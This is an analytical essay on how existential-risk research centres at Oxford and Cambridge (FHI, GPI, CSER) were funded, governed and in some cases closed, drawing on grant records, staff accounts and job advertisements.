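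Neither Cremer nor Kemp appears to have lost a post because of *Democratising Risk*. Kemp was still at CSER in 2022, when he led a widely discussed article on catastrophic climate change. Open Book Publishers later published the critique as a chapter (Cremer and Kemp 2024) in an anthology co-edited by SJ Beard of CSER. This is good evidence that scholars could publish such criticism and continue their careers. But it leaves out people who decided not to publish, a selection problem much like the anthropic shadow.

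### Why the number of funders matters

No one has identified a case in which an effective-altruist funder withdrew a grant because of the paper. There is much stronger evidence that scholars were afraid, and fear can keep people from speaking openly even if every funder is fair.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a funder would hold a critical paper against them. If that funder is the only one in the field, publishing carries a 5 per cent chance of ending their career there, and many people would decide that one paper was not worth the risk. If there were four such funders deciding independently, the chance that all four would turn against the researcher would be about one in 160,000, so the researcher could publish without worrying much about any of them.

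The funders in this field were not independent of one another. Beckstead worked with FHI, then assessed it for Open Philanthropy, and later ran the FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised. Someone who believed they had offended one of these people had reason to worry about several sources of money.

Cremer's post calls for the movement to break up its big funding bodies, make their decisions more open and rely less on rich technology donors. One respondent asked who could break up a private foundation, since its money belongs to the people who set it up. The respondent also pointed out that academics can already apply for government grants. But research councils had funded very little of this work, so scholars had few sources of money outside the movement.

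Kemp had more protection than Cremer. When the paper came out, Kemp's centre, CSER, had a current grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation and salary funding from the Isaac Newton Trust, and Open Philanthropy's database listed no grants to it. CSER was not entirely independent of donors committed to the cause, because it received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Cremer co-wrote the paper while working at FHI, which depended mainly on Open Philanthropy.

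The alternative approaches that Cremer and Kemp cite also came from places with other sources of money. Liu and his co-authors worked in Copenhagen. Shahar Avin and colleagues at CSER published another approach in 2018, during CSER's first Templeton grant, which classifies catastrophes by the vital systems they would damage and how the harm would spread. These two examples fit Cremer and Kemp's argument better than anything in the funders' replies does, but they are too few to show that mixed funding produces more varied ideas. CSER had also hired people from a wider range of disciplines than FHI's founders came from.

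## Why the Future of Humanity Institute closed, 2018 to 2024

FHI still had money when Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. In 2018 it had won the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, but never managed to spend a large part of the money. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

Most of the public evidence comes from people who worked at FHI. Sandberg wrote the institute's own history, which he concedes is not unbiased, and the journalist Tom Ough interviewed many former staff. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with a short general statement. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment. Accounts of the faculty's reasons therefore come largely from people who resented its decisions.

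### The freeze

FHI was most crowded in October 2019. Its AI governance team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, was becoming its largest. The Research Scholars Programme, led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, brought in young researchers for two years at a time.

Ough (2025) writes in *The Misfit Prodigy* that the hiring freeze came in late 2020, along with a ban on fundraising, and shocked the staff. He attributes the freeze to the university, whereas the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement attributes it to the faculty. The shock is a little surprising, because in 2019 the staff had used a shared document to list and vote on things that might destroy the institute. Many of their suggestions involved administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze.

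FHI negotiated occasional exceptions to the freeze, but because its contracts lasted two or three years, it had to keep hiring just to stay the same size. If 40 people had contracts averaging two and a half years, 16 contracts would expire each year. If about 30 per cent were extended, FHI's usual rate, and nobody who left was replaced, the institute would have lost 11 people in the first year without dismissing anyone, and would have been down to about 23 after 18 months.

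The real decline was probably steeper, because people also resigned. By June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017, when its budget of about £1 million a year would have paid for roughly 13 people at £75,000 each. In the personal essay *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg (2024) admits that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

### Why so much of the money stayed unspent

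FHI was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, so it needed the faculty's help to appoint people and receive grants. It could not use a grant, even one worth millions of pounds, until the faculty's administrators had processed it.

Hiring was slow even before the freeze. New staff had to fit Oxford's pay scales and meet its usual expectations about academic background. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, which was a problem for FHI because it wanted computer scientists and biologists. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI had once lost a new recruit because the faculty was slow. Sandberg blames the unspent part of the 2018 grant on the faculty's "limited" administrative capacity for hiring, and then on the freezes. Part of the grant was also conditional on hiring, so FHI couldn't collect all of it while it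 was unable to hire.

Receiving money was slow too. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, an FHI administrator still had to read and write 308 emails before the money reached the institute's account within the faculty. At five minutes an email, that is about 26 hours of work. The administrator jokingly made the figure a unit of effort called "the Oxford". The number comes from FHI and doesn't show who caused the delay. Other people in the university must have dealt with many of the same emails, so the grant presumably took a good deal of their time as well.

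A more serious case came during the first wave of Covid-19. FHI researchers had set up a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day and gave tailored analysis to officials from several governments. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to produce forecasts for the whole world some months ahead and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to spend it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

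Kulveit told Ough that the crisis moved faster than universities process grants, and he worried that the same would be true of other risks that FHI studied. If the expansion was meant to warn people about a second wave, the funder must have made the offer by about mid-2020, before the hiring freeze that Ough describes. Ordinary procedures were enough to stop the project, even if nobody in the faculty was hostile to it.

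### People leave, 2021 and 2022

The AI governance team left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. FHI lost its largest team, and the team's later success showed that this kind of research could do well without Oxford's name.

FHI also asked Open Philanthropy, its main donor, to make the case for greater autonomy to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university. Staff told Ough that this was not well received. The university has given no account of the approach.

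Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 and explained why in a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read the letter, describes it as gentle but containing serious criticisms. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who did not put enough effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university, and that this had harmed the institute.

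The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Ough that it was well meant but "set us back administratively by about a year". If he is right, this may be because the letter confirmed the faculty's complaints with a senior insider's view that FHI's director neglected the relationship.

Tanya Singh, who had held several senior administrative jobs at FHI, left in June 2022. Bostrom recalls her working 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. After she left, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator, who covered only a fraction of her hours. That year the institute also lost the ability to update its website. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, told Ough that it felt like FHI "was dying a slow death."

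### Bostrom's suspension

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, aged 23. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and that he liked the sentence and thought it true. He had then used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear it. He published the email himself because Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic, had found it and seemed likely to release it.

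In his apology, Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it, but he also wrote that he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and one former member called it insensitive.

The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated, and barred him from contacting colleagues or doing any work for FHI. His staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but according to Ough's sources, the university refused to discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director. In August 2023 a representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He went back to work after FHI had been without its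 director for seven months.

### Rescue plans and closure

During these years, senior staff considered several ways to save the institute. Bostrom could have stayed in charge of research and handed management to a chief executive. FHI could have joined one of Oxford's colleges, and it discussed a transfer with the Faculty of Physics. It could also have left the university, as the governance team had done.

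None of this happened. Staff were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. They suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the move to physics, but Ough reports no evidence for this. Bostrom now wishes that he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. An independent FHI could have kept far more of its people, though it would have needed Open Philanthropy's agreement to take the unspent money with it.

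The faculty announced its decision about the remaining contracts in late 2023. Hammond learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer. Sandberg, Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler were among those who stayed to the end. Sandberg had arrived in 2006, but his 18 years at Oxford gave him little protection when the university closed the institute.

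### What Oxford said

The university told the student newspaper Cherwell that it had taken "the difficult decision" to close FHI, and thanked the researchers for an important contribution (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*). The headline quotes Torres. In a later statement, printed in the Oxford Times, the university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It added that researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue the work.

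Neither statement gives a reason. The only specific reason comes second-hand from Bostrom, who says the university told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and says he was told it did not. Oxford has not contradicted him.

### Six explanations and two decisions

The 2020 freeze and the 2023 decision to end the contracts may have had different causes. Some popular explanations cannot account for the freeze because they rely on events that happened after it.

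| Possible cause | Freeze, 2020 | End of contracts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited administrative capacity | Strong explanation | Weaker, because FHI had shrunk |
| Poor management and neglect of the faculty | Strong explanation | Strong explanation |
| Different measures of academic worth | Contributed | Contributed |
| Hostility in the faculty | Possible | Possible |
| Effective altruism and FTX | FTX had not yet collapsed | Possible, no direct evidence |
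| The 1996 email | Not yet public | Possible, but Oxford denied it, according to Bostrom |

Both sides agree that there was too little administrative capacity. Sandberg names this as a cause of the unspent money, and Bostrom says it is the reason Oxford gave him. A department that normally appoints a few philosophers a year would struggle to process dozens of fixed-term contracts, visas, visitors and foreign grants.

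The donors' money may not have covered the extra work. On Coefficient Giving's current terms, a £13.4 million grant would include about £1.2 million for overheads. If the real overheads were 60 per cent of direct costs, Oxford would have had to find another £6.1 million over three years. The true extra cost would have been lower, since Oxford already had most of its buildings and offices, and Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 separately for FHI's administration. But the faculty could reasonably have seen each new grant as more work for people who were already busy.

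Lack of capacity is a less convincing reason for closing FHI in 2023. By then the institute was a fraction of its former size and needed much less administration. If the faculty had wanted only to be rid of the paperwork, it should also have welcomed a transfer to physics. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI. The faculty evidently had the capacity for a centre it wanted, though a new lab might be far easier to run than FHI had been.

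The evidence of poor management is unusually good because much of it comes from FHI's own people, who had no obvious reason to make it up. Sandberg writes that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics", made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and kept its informal early structure for too long as it grew. Ough quotes a comment by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI from 2011, that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

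Many of the offences were small. The faculty criticised staff for using Gmail instead of the university's email system and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a visitor, and the faculty ended up paying the monthly charges. But an administrator who has to deal with such things every week will be less inclined to hurry when the same institute needs a favour.

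Ó hÉigeartaigh also recalls that when he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything. He began meeting him once a month to explain what FHI wanted to do. Nearly all of it was possible, although FHI sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring. The administrator later worked on a bank holiday to help a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport with a visa problem. At least in 2011, FHI had caused part of the trouble itself, and a fairly modest effort could fix it. Ó hÉigeartaigh expects that by the later years both sides were too frustrated for this to work, and other former staff put more of the blame on Oxford.

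Carla Cremer, the former research scholar who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, blames Bostrom's character. She told Ough that stubbornness may be good in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute that has to deal with university politics. Cremer was already a critic of the field, but her complaint is close to the one in Cotton-Barratt's much friendlier letter.

Oxford's philosophers and FHI's researchers also valued different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the philosophy faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". By this time, most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers. The faculty still had to handle their contracts, but a good paper on machine learning or vaccine policy would probably have done little for the faculty's standing. An academic from another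 department had the impression that the philosophers did not think much of FHI.

The faculty and FHI also planned over different timescales. Bostrom described the faculty's approach to hiring as finding someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing that person on retirement 40 years later. FHI wanted to change its subjects as the world changed. Some of its members also took seriously Bostrom's argument that any delay in reaching a good long-term future wastes an enormous amount of possible happiness, which must have made a slow committee especially frustrating. These differences explain why the faculty did not fight to keep FHI. But both sides had tolerated them since 2005, so something else, most likely FHI's growth, must explain why the faculty acted in 2020.

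Every former staff member Ough asked about the freezes believed they were meant to throttle the institute. Several said that relations grew worse after Timpson became chair in 2018. The record donation came the same year, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new chair from that of the institute's rapid growth. One alumnus wondered about jealousy, and a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement, suspected a personal grudge. These are guesses about the motives of people who have not given their side. The faculty's behaviour is mixed evidence. It allowed exceptions to the freeze and lent FHI an administrator, which would be odd if it was determined to destroy the institute, but it also kept the restrictions for more than three years, long after FHI had shrunk.

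FHI's connection with effective altruism was visible. In 2021 it moved into Trajan House, an office building it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In the summer of 2022 some of its staff travelled back and forth to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried and his allies were planning their philanthropy. When FTX collapsed that November, the scandal damaged the reputation of everyone associated with him. It probably didn't cost FHI much income, because the faculty had already stopped it from raising funds.

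The email affair did more direct damage, because it removed the director for seven months. It may also have made it harder for anyone in Oxford to speak up for FHI. But FHI had been shrinking for more than two years before the email became public, and the Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty and had close links to effective altruism, outlived FHI. Someone who thinks the email was the real reason for the closure can point out that the decision on contracts came only a few months after the university cleared Bostrom in August 2023, and that a university would hardly admit to closing an institute over something for which it had just cleared the director.

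The most likely explanation is that FHI grew faster than the faculty could administer it, after years when its leaders had done little to earn the faculty's patience. That would be enough to cause the freeze. By late 2023 the institute was small, its reputation had suffered twice in a year, and letting the last contracts end was easier than repairing the relationship. Ord told former staff at a pub gathering that FHI's closure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes.

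### Rich, and easy to close

Grants were still available to FHI when its host stopped the work. Every job depended on Open Philanthropy or another donor for money, and on the faculty's willingness to issue a contract. Funders who worry about a research group usually ask what would happen if its grants stopped, but counting FHI's sources of income would have missed its dependence on the faculty. A second donor as large as the first would not have helped, because FHI would have been unable to spend that money too.

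The donations made the problem worse by letting the institute expand without making itself useful to other departments. Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the body that housed it. Its researchers did not have to teach, so no degree course would suffer if they left, and most had no permanent post in the faculty. Other departments used some of their work, but none was ready to take the institute in. If a dozen members of FHI had each taught undergraduates for a few hours a week, the faculty would have had to replace that teaching when the institute closed. But they would also have had less time for research, and freedom from teaching was one of the things that attracted people to FHI.

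Permanent posts would have done more to protect individual researchers than to protect the institute. A university can close a centre and keep its professors, so if some of the 2018 award had endowed chairs, a few people might still be working on existential risk at Oxford. But FHI would have had to persuade the faculty to create the chairs, and the faculty would have had a large say in who held them, both at first and after each retirement. Bostrom preferred short contracts, which let him drop staff who did not fit, but these contracts later made it easy for the faculty to let all the staff go.

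The approach to the vice-chancellor shows how little power a research donor may have over a university. Open Philanthropy's record donation was less than a quarter of what James Martin had given Oxford in 2005. Withdrawing the foundation's money would have hurt only FHI and left the faculty with fewer contracts to process. Academics are also wary of donors who try to influence how a university governs itself. Asking a donor to bypass the faculty and complain to the vice-chancellor probably confirmed the view that FHI thought the rules did not apply to it.

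The closure may have been less avoidable than this account suggests. FHI was a large, fast-moving group of mostly non-philosophers, working in a philosophy faculty on subjects without an established discipline. Perhaps any such unit would have ended the same way, however polite its director. Sandberg takes a similar view, comparing Oxford to a coral reef full of holes in which odd fish can hide, and saying that FHI "grew too big for its hole". FHI also lasted 19 years on what began as a three-year grant. Sandberg reports a friend's suggestion that all organisations should close after 20 years and start again if anyone still needs them.

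The Global Priorities Institute survived beyond 2024, but that does not refute this, because it was a much more conventional academic institute and so a poor test of what happens to unconventional ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings are better evidence that FHI's leaders had some choice. But he was managing an institute with a handful of researchers, and a monthly meeting is much less certain to have been enough for one with forty.

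## Oxford after the closure: the Global Priorities Institute and its successors

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) published papers in respected journals, the kind of work that Oxford's philosophy faculty valued. It still closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in January 2018 under Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosophy professor. Its *History of GPI* describes its mission as answering unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, judged impartially. It began with philosophy and economics and later added psychology. Its first focus was longtermism, but only part of its research concerned existential risk, and other papers covered animal welfare, charitable giving and consciousness.

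In January 2022 the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) reported that it had grown continuously and had 15 full-time researchers. It therefore kept hiring after the faculty froze FHI's recruitment in 2020, so the faculty probably objected to FHI in particular, not to every institute with the same donor. GPI was also less than half the size FHI had reached, which made it easier to run.

### Six grants from one funder

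GPI's main donor was Open Philanthropy, as FHI's had been. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy's database listed six grants to the institute.

| Awarded | Dollars | Pounds | Term and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3,112,969 | £2,410,953 | Five years, general support |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | Not stated | General support |
| June 2021 | $3,333,997 | £2,391,333 | Four years, general support |
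| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | £2,005,206 | Two years, general support |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | £2,065,000 | Operational costs |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 | £2,395,000 | Operational costs |
| Total | $17,626,434 | About £14 million | |

The 2018 figure includes a supplement from August 2019, and the last entry combines two grants, according to Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (October 2023)* (2023). The database lists no later grants to GPI, but it would not show money that Open Philanthropy gave to another organisation for the institute's benefit. The total averages about £1.9 million for each year that GPI existed. If 15 researchers cost £75,000 each per year, their posts would have used £1.1 million of that, leaving the rest for administrators, visitors, students and events.

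According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* page, two private philanthropists also committed £2 million when GPI opened. They are not named, so they could be effective altruists or ordinary Oxford benefactors. If they paid in full and nobody else gave a large sum, Open Philanthropy supplied about 87 per cent of GPI's money, compared with 78 per cent of FHI's large grants after 2015.

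Open Philanthropy filed the first three grants, worth $9.7 million, under "Other Areas" and only the last three under global catastrophic risks, so anyone using the database to add up spending on existential risk could easily miss more than half of this money. The funder's reasons for the grants changed more abruptly than the institute's research did. It first supported GPI to help effective altruism, and in 2021 to enlarge the community of people who study humanity's long-run future.

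Open Philanthropy also chose its grants differently from a research council. Its Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount of the 2020 award by combining its members' judgments. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2018 grant, later co-wrote a philosophy paper with Teruji Thomas of GPI. Such collaboration is normal in a small field, but a research council would usually try to keep an applicant's close colleagues off the panel.

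### Fellows without tenure and a director on leave

The first grant was to pay for three "early-career, non-tenured research fellows", two operations staff and a larger office, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* (2018). The 2020 grant was for more fellows of the same kind. The £14 million that Open Philanthropy eventually gave could have endowed four permanent professorships at £3 million each, but it arrived in instalments over almost six years and nobody had offered it as an endowment.

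Temporary posts suited one of GPI's aims, getting academics elsewhere to take up its questions. A fellow who spends three years at Oxford and then joins another philosophy department may teach the subject there for decades. The field could gain permanent posts in this way even if GPI never had any. But this depends on fellows getting those jobs and continuing to work on the subject once they have to satisfy a different department.

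Several of GPI's more senior people already had posts elsewhere. Its second director, Eva Vivalt, was an economist on leave from the University of Toronto. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt told colleagues in 2023 that she would return to Toronto that autumn to teach. She also mentioned Julian Jamison, on leave from Exeter, and Mattie Toma, visiting from Warwick Business School. This arrangement gave GPI experienced economists without its having to create permanent posts, and the economists kept their job security. But universities do not usually allow indefinite leave, so GPI would have needed to keep finding replacements.

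### What the institute published

GPI's list of publications marks its own staff, so their work can be separated from that of affiliates and outsiders. Staff wrote or co-wrote ten papers in four of the most selective philosophy journals: five in *Noûs*, two each in *Ethics* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and one in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. This is a strong record for a group of mostly junior researchers over seven years, and publications like these help philosophers get permanent jobs.

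The economics record depended much more on outsiders. The list includes papers in the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica* and the *Journal of Political Economy*, three of the most prestigious economics journals, but all are by affiliates at other universities or unaffiliated authors. One of the best-placed staff papers, Vivalt's 2020 article on how far the results of development projects apply elsewhere, appeared before she became director. She wanted to expand the network of affiliates, and to do more empirical work because GPI's economists had concentrated on theory.

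Some philosophers at GPI attacked arguments on which the case for studying existential risk depends. In "High Risk, Low Reward", David Thorstad questioned whether reducing extinction risk is as valuable as longtermists think, even if the risk is high. In the simplest version of his argument, humanity faces the same risk every century. If that risk is 20 per cent, humanity will survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating only this century's risk raises the average to five. If the risk is 1 per cent, the average rises from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so eliminating this century's risk is no more valuable when the risk is higher.

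Longtermists can reply that the danger may be temporary. If humanity is passing through an unusually risky period and will be much safer afterwards, surviving this century could secure a very long future. The argument then depends on whether there is good reason to expect that safer period.

Thomas, meanwhile, wrote a paper called "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow", about the bias that FHI had proposed to study with its European grant.

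This work bears on the dispute over donors' influence. Thorstad's "The Scope of Longtermism" was public by May 2021, and GPI posted "High Risk, Low Reward" in July 2023. Open Philanthropy made further grants to the institute after each paper, including more than $3 million three months after the second. It evidently did not stop funding the institute because a fellow there had criticised a belief the funder held. Cremer and Kemp could answer that Thorstad was using the field's own methods of counting expected benefits, whereas they objected to its underlying values. GPI also employed some of longtermism's best-known defenders, so funding it was not the same as funding longtermism's critics.

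### No stated reason for closing

GPI's closing page gives the date but no reason. FHI had complained in its statement, quoted by Ough, of "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. The lack of a similar complaint from GPI is only weak evidence that relations were better, because staff who hoped to keep working at Oxford had good reason to be tactful.

The dates of the grants are consistent with GPI running out of money. The four-year grant from June 2021 would have ended in about June 2025, a month or so before the closure, and the two-year grant from August 2022 would have ended in about August 2024. But the published descriptions of the 2023 grants give no end dates. And even if Open Philanthropy made no more grants, it may have stopped because GPI was going to close for some other reason.

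A change of leadership could also have contributed to the closure. Vivalt's leave from Toronto was temporary, and the institute had already replaced one director. In November 2024, eight months before closing, GPI published new research agendas. Its staff may have expected to follow them for years, or they may have known the institute was closing and wanted others to continue the work.

GPI is of limited use as a comparison with FHI. Its closure shows that good journal papers and a conventional subject were not enough to make an Oxford institute last. But if GPI ran out of money, its closure shows the risk of relying on one funder, whereas FHI still had money it could not spend.

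### Later jobs, and a new group in London

GPI's clearest employment record is for its economics programme for graduates preparing to apply for doctorates. Its alumni went on to 14 places at institutions including Berkeley, Stanford, Chicago, MIT, Oxford and the London School of Economics (LSE). Most were presumably doctoral places, which brought people into economics but did not yet give them permanent posts. GPI's closing page does not list later jobs for the philosophy fellows.

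By late 2026 Christian Tarsney, who wrote one of the *Noûs* papers, was at the University of Toronto at Scarborough, according to PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research*. Greaves was still at Oxford. Her professorship had never depended on GPI, which makes her the clearest example of someone who could keep working on these questions there without the institute.

Andreas Mogensen, one of GPI's most productive philosophers, had moved to LSE and was leading a new Global Priorities Research Group. Its stated aim is very close to GPI's, with an emphasis on deciding impartially which of the world's problems deserve priority. In autumn 2026 it advertised two four-year research posts, ideally starting in September 2027, with salaries from £43,277. According to LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*, the researchers must spend at least half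 their time on the group's agenda, which they will help to set. Experience of AI is desirable but not essential.

The posts give junior researchers an unusual amount of freedom, and they last four years, longer than most FHI contracts. But they are fixed-term, and the advertisement does not list their funder. If each post cost £75,000 a year, the two would cost £600,000 over four years, about as much as Open Philanthropy gave GPI every four months.

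The group's first workshop is due on 16 and 17 December 2026. Six of the eight announced speakers worked at GPI, wrote for its working paper series or co-wrote papers with its staff. GPI's network has so far outlasted the institute, although most of these people have jobs at other universities and would probably have stayed in touch anyway.

### AI governance at the Martin School

When Oxford closed FHI, it predicted that researchers elsewhere in the university would continue the work. But Bostrom resigned from Oxford after the closure, according to The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. His website later listed him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Macrostrategy had been one of FHI's main subjects.

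The largest new grant went to the Oxford Martin School, which had paid for most of FHI's first decade. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 over four years for a programme in technical AI governance within the school's existing AI Governance Initiative. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) says the money will support postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty whose technical analysis can help govern AI. For example, if governments agreed to limit the training of very powerful systems, they would need a way to check that companies were complying.

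This grant came less than a year after FHI closed and four months before GPI did. That makes it unlikely that GPI closed because Open Philanthropy had given up on Oxford or because Oxford had decided to refuse its money. The university may even be subsidising the work. If Open Philanthropy's usual 10 per cent cap on overheads applies and actual overheads are 60 per cent of direct costs, Oxford will have to find about £1.9 million itself.

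The grant is worth about £1.06 million a year, a little over half of what GPI received on average, and it covers a narrower range of subjects. A philosopher studying how bad extinction would be, or a biologist worried about pandemics, might not fit the programme. Some of its researchers may have no interest in extinction, since technical ways of checking on AI companies also help with lesser harms.

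Open Philanthropy's support has moved to another part of the university and become smaller. The new host, the Martin School, is more secure than the old ones because it has its own endowment and many other programmes, and would survive if the funder left. The researchers are not much more secure, because postgraduates and postdocs normally leave after a few years and visiting faculty have jobs elsewhere. When the four years end, in about 2029, the school will have to find new money for the programme or let its contracts run out.

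## Permanent posts at Cambridge and elsewhere, 2022 to 2026

Ten years after its launch, CSER still ran on fixed-term grants. Over the next few years it hired a professor from Columbia as director, started a master's degree and found a donor to endow a chair. Unlike the directorship, the degree and everything CSER had won before, the chair did not need continued funding.

### A director for five years, then for one

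The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) announces a $1 million grant to CSER. It says the institute's support over the previous year let CSER fund a director for a full five years, and that the centre could not have recruited one otherwise.

The grant was worth about £790,000, enough to fund a professor at £120,000 a year for five years with about £190,000 left over. As an endowment paying out 4 per cent a year, it would have yielded about £32,000 annually, roughly a quarter of what a professor costs.

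Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, became director of CSER in July 2023. According to CSER (2023), he had run a research programme on the history and future of planetary threats and taught a course called "The History of the End of the World". He had also studied how badly warnings of catastrophe can turn out, in a critical book on the movement to stop the "population explosion", whose supporters had feared famines.

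By November 2024 CSER was looking for his successor, because Columbia had offered to make him vice dean for AI initiatives. He stayed on CSER's advisory board. Five years of guaranteed salary is generous for this field, but it competes poorly with a promotion at a university where one already has a professorship.

CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) advertised a one-year post starting in January 2025, full-time or part-time. The new director could come on secondment, working at Cambridge while still employed by another institution. CSER wanted to use the year to develop the case for a permanent directorship, "conditional on the success" of its new master's degree. The director's duties included raising funds and leading the effort to secure CSER's future in the university.

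The one-year term is a little puzzling, because Connelly had used about a year and a half of a five-year post, which should have left money for another three and a half years. Perhaps the Future of Life Institute had meant the money only for Connelly, or CSER had spent some of it on other things. A one-year term may also have suited CSER, which wanted the university to take over the salary, since Cambridge had little reason to decide whether to do so while a donor was paying.

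S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war, climate change and AI, took over in March 2025. Her Cambridge biography, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, describes her as tenured at the University of Helsinki, so she may still have a job there to return to. She had directed an interdisciplinary master's programme there since 2021, which was useful experience because her new post might depend on such a programme.

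The University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* (2026) shows that Amadae was still director in May 2026, two months after a one-year term would have ended. Cambridge had evidently extended the job, though not necessarily permanently. CSER's two directors, like the economists who ran or visited GPI while on leave, had made their careers in departments elsewhere.

### A degree that earns fees

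A degree brings in fees every autumn, which a university can use to pay permanent staff. Unlike FHI, which had chosen to avoid teaching, CSER chose to teach an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, a master's course lasting one academic year. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2* (2024) advertised for two people to lead the course and called it the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. The first students were to arrive in October 2025.

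According to the University of Cambridge, each student attends at least 48 hours of seminars. Half of these are in two core modules, which cover what causes global risks, what makes them worse and what people can do about them. The rest are in four electives, whose topics change with staff interests. Students also spend eight hours on methods for thinking about the future. They write three essays and a dissertation, totalling up to 24,500 words, and each student gets ten hours of individual supervision.

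The core seminars take about as much work to teach to thirty students as to ten, but supervision and marking increase with the number of students. Thirty students would need 300 hours of supervision and could hand in 735,000 words. A larger intake would bring CSER more money but take more of its staff's time away from research.

Cambridge's main page for the course gives neither a fee nor student numbers, so the following figures are only illustrative. If an assistant professor costs £75,000 a year, and £10,000 of each student's fee is left for CSER's salaries after the university has met its other costs, 15 students would pay for two assistant professors and 23 for three. Adding a director at £120,000 to those three would take 35 students. If only £5,000 per student were left, the same four people would need 69 students, and supervising them would take 690 hours a year.

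There are some signs that the course has started well. The University of Cambridge called it "popular" when advertising for a further assistant professor. The decision to hire is better evidence than that description, since universities usually praise their own courses. University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) dates the advertisement to 16 December 2025, about ten weeks after the first students were due. By then Cambridge could have known how many people had applied and enrolled, but it could hardly have known whether the degree would last. It has since opened applications for October 2027, the third autumn of the course.

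### Teachers with end dates

The people who teach the degree do not have permanent posts. The University of Cambridge advertised two assistant professorships in 2024, with funding for four years "in the first instance". The Institute for Technology and Humanity later named the new staff as Charlotte Hammer, who studies infectious disease, and Alexandru Marcoci, who studies how AI affects social and democratic institutions. Hammer was already affiliated with CSER, since CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, an undated staff list from another Cambridge centre, includes her as a research affiliate. The further post, due to start by September 2026, had funding for three years.

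Assistant professors in other parts of Cambridge often get much more security. In a single week in February 2026, the university's official journal, the *Cambridge University Reporter*, listed five new ones in engineering, history and history of art (*Vacancies, appointments, etc*, 2026). All five were appointed "until the retiring age", subject to five years' probation, so they could still lose their jobs if their work disappoints. Hammer and Marcoci could lose theirs even if they do everything well, because the money could run out.

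After four years, Hammer and Marcoci would normally get open-ended contracts, but Cambridge would still have to fund their salaries from fees or another grant.

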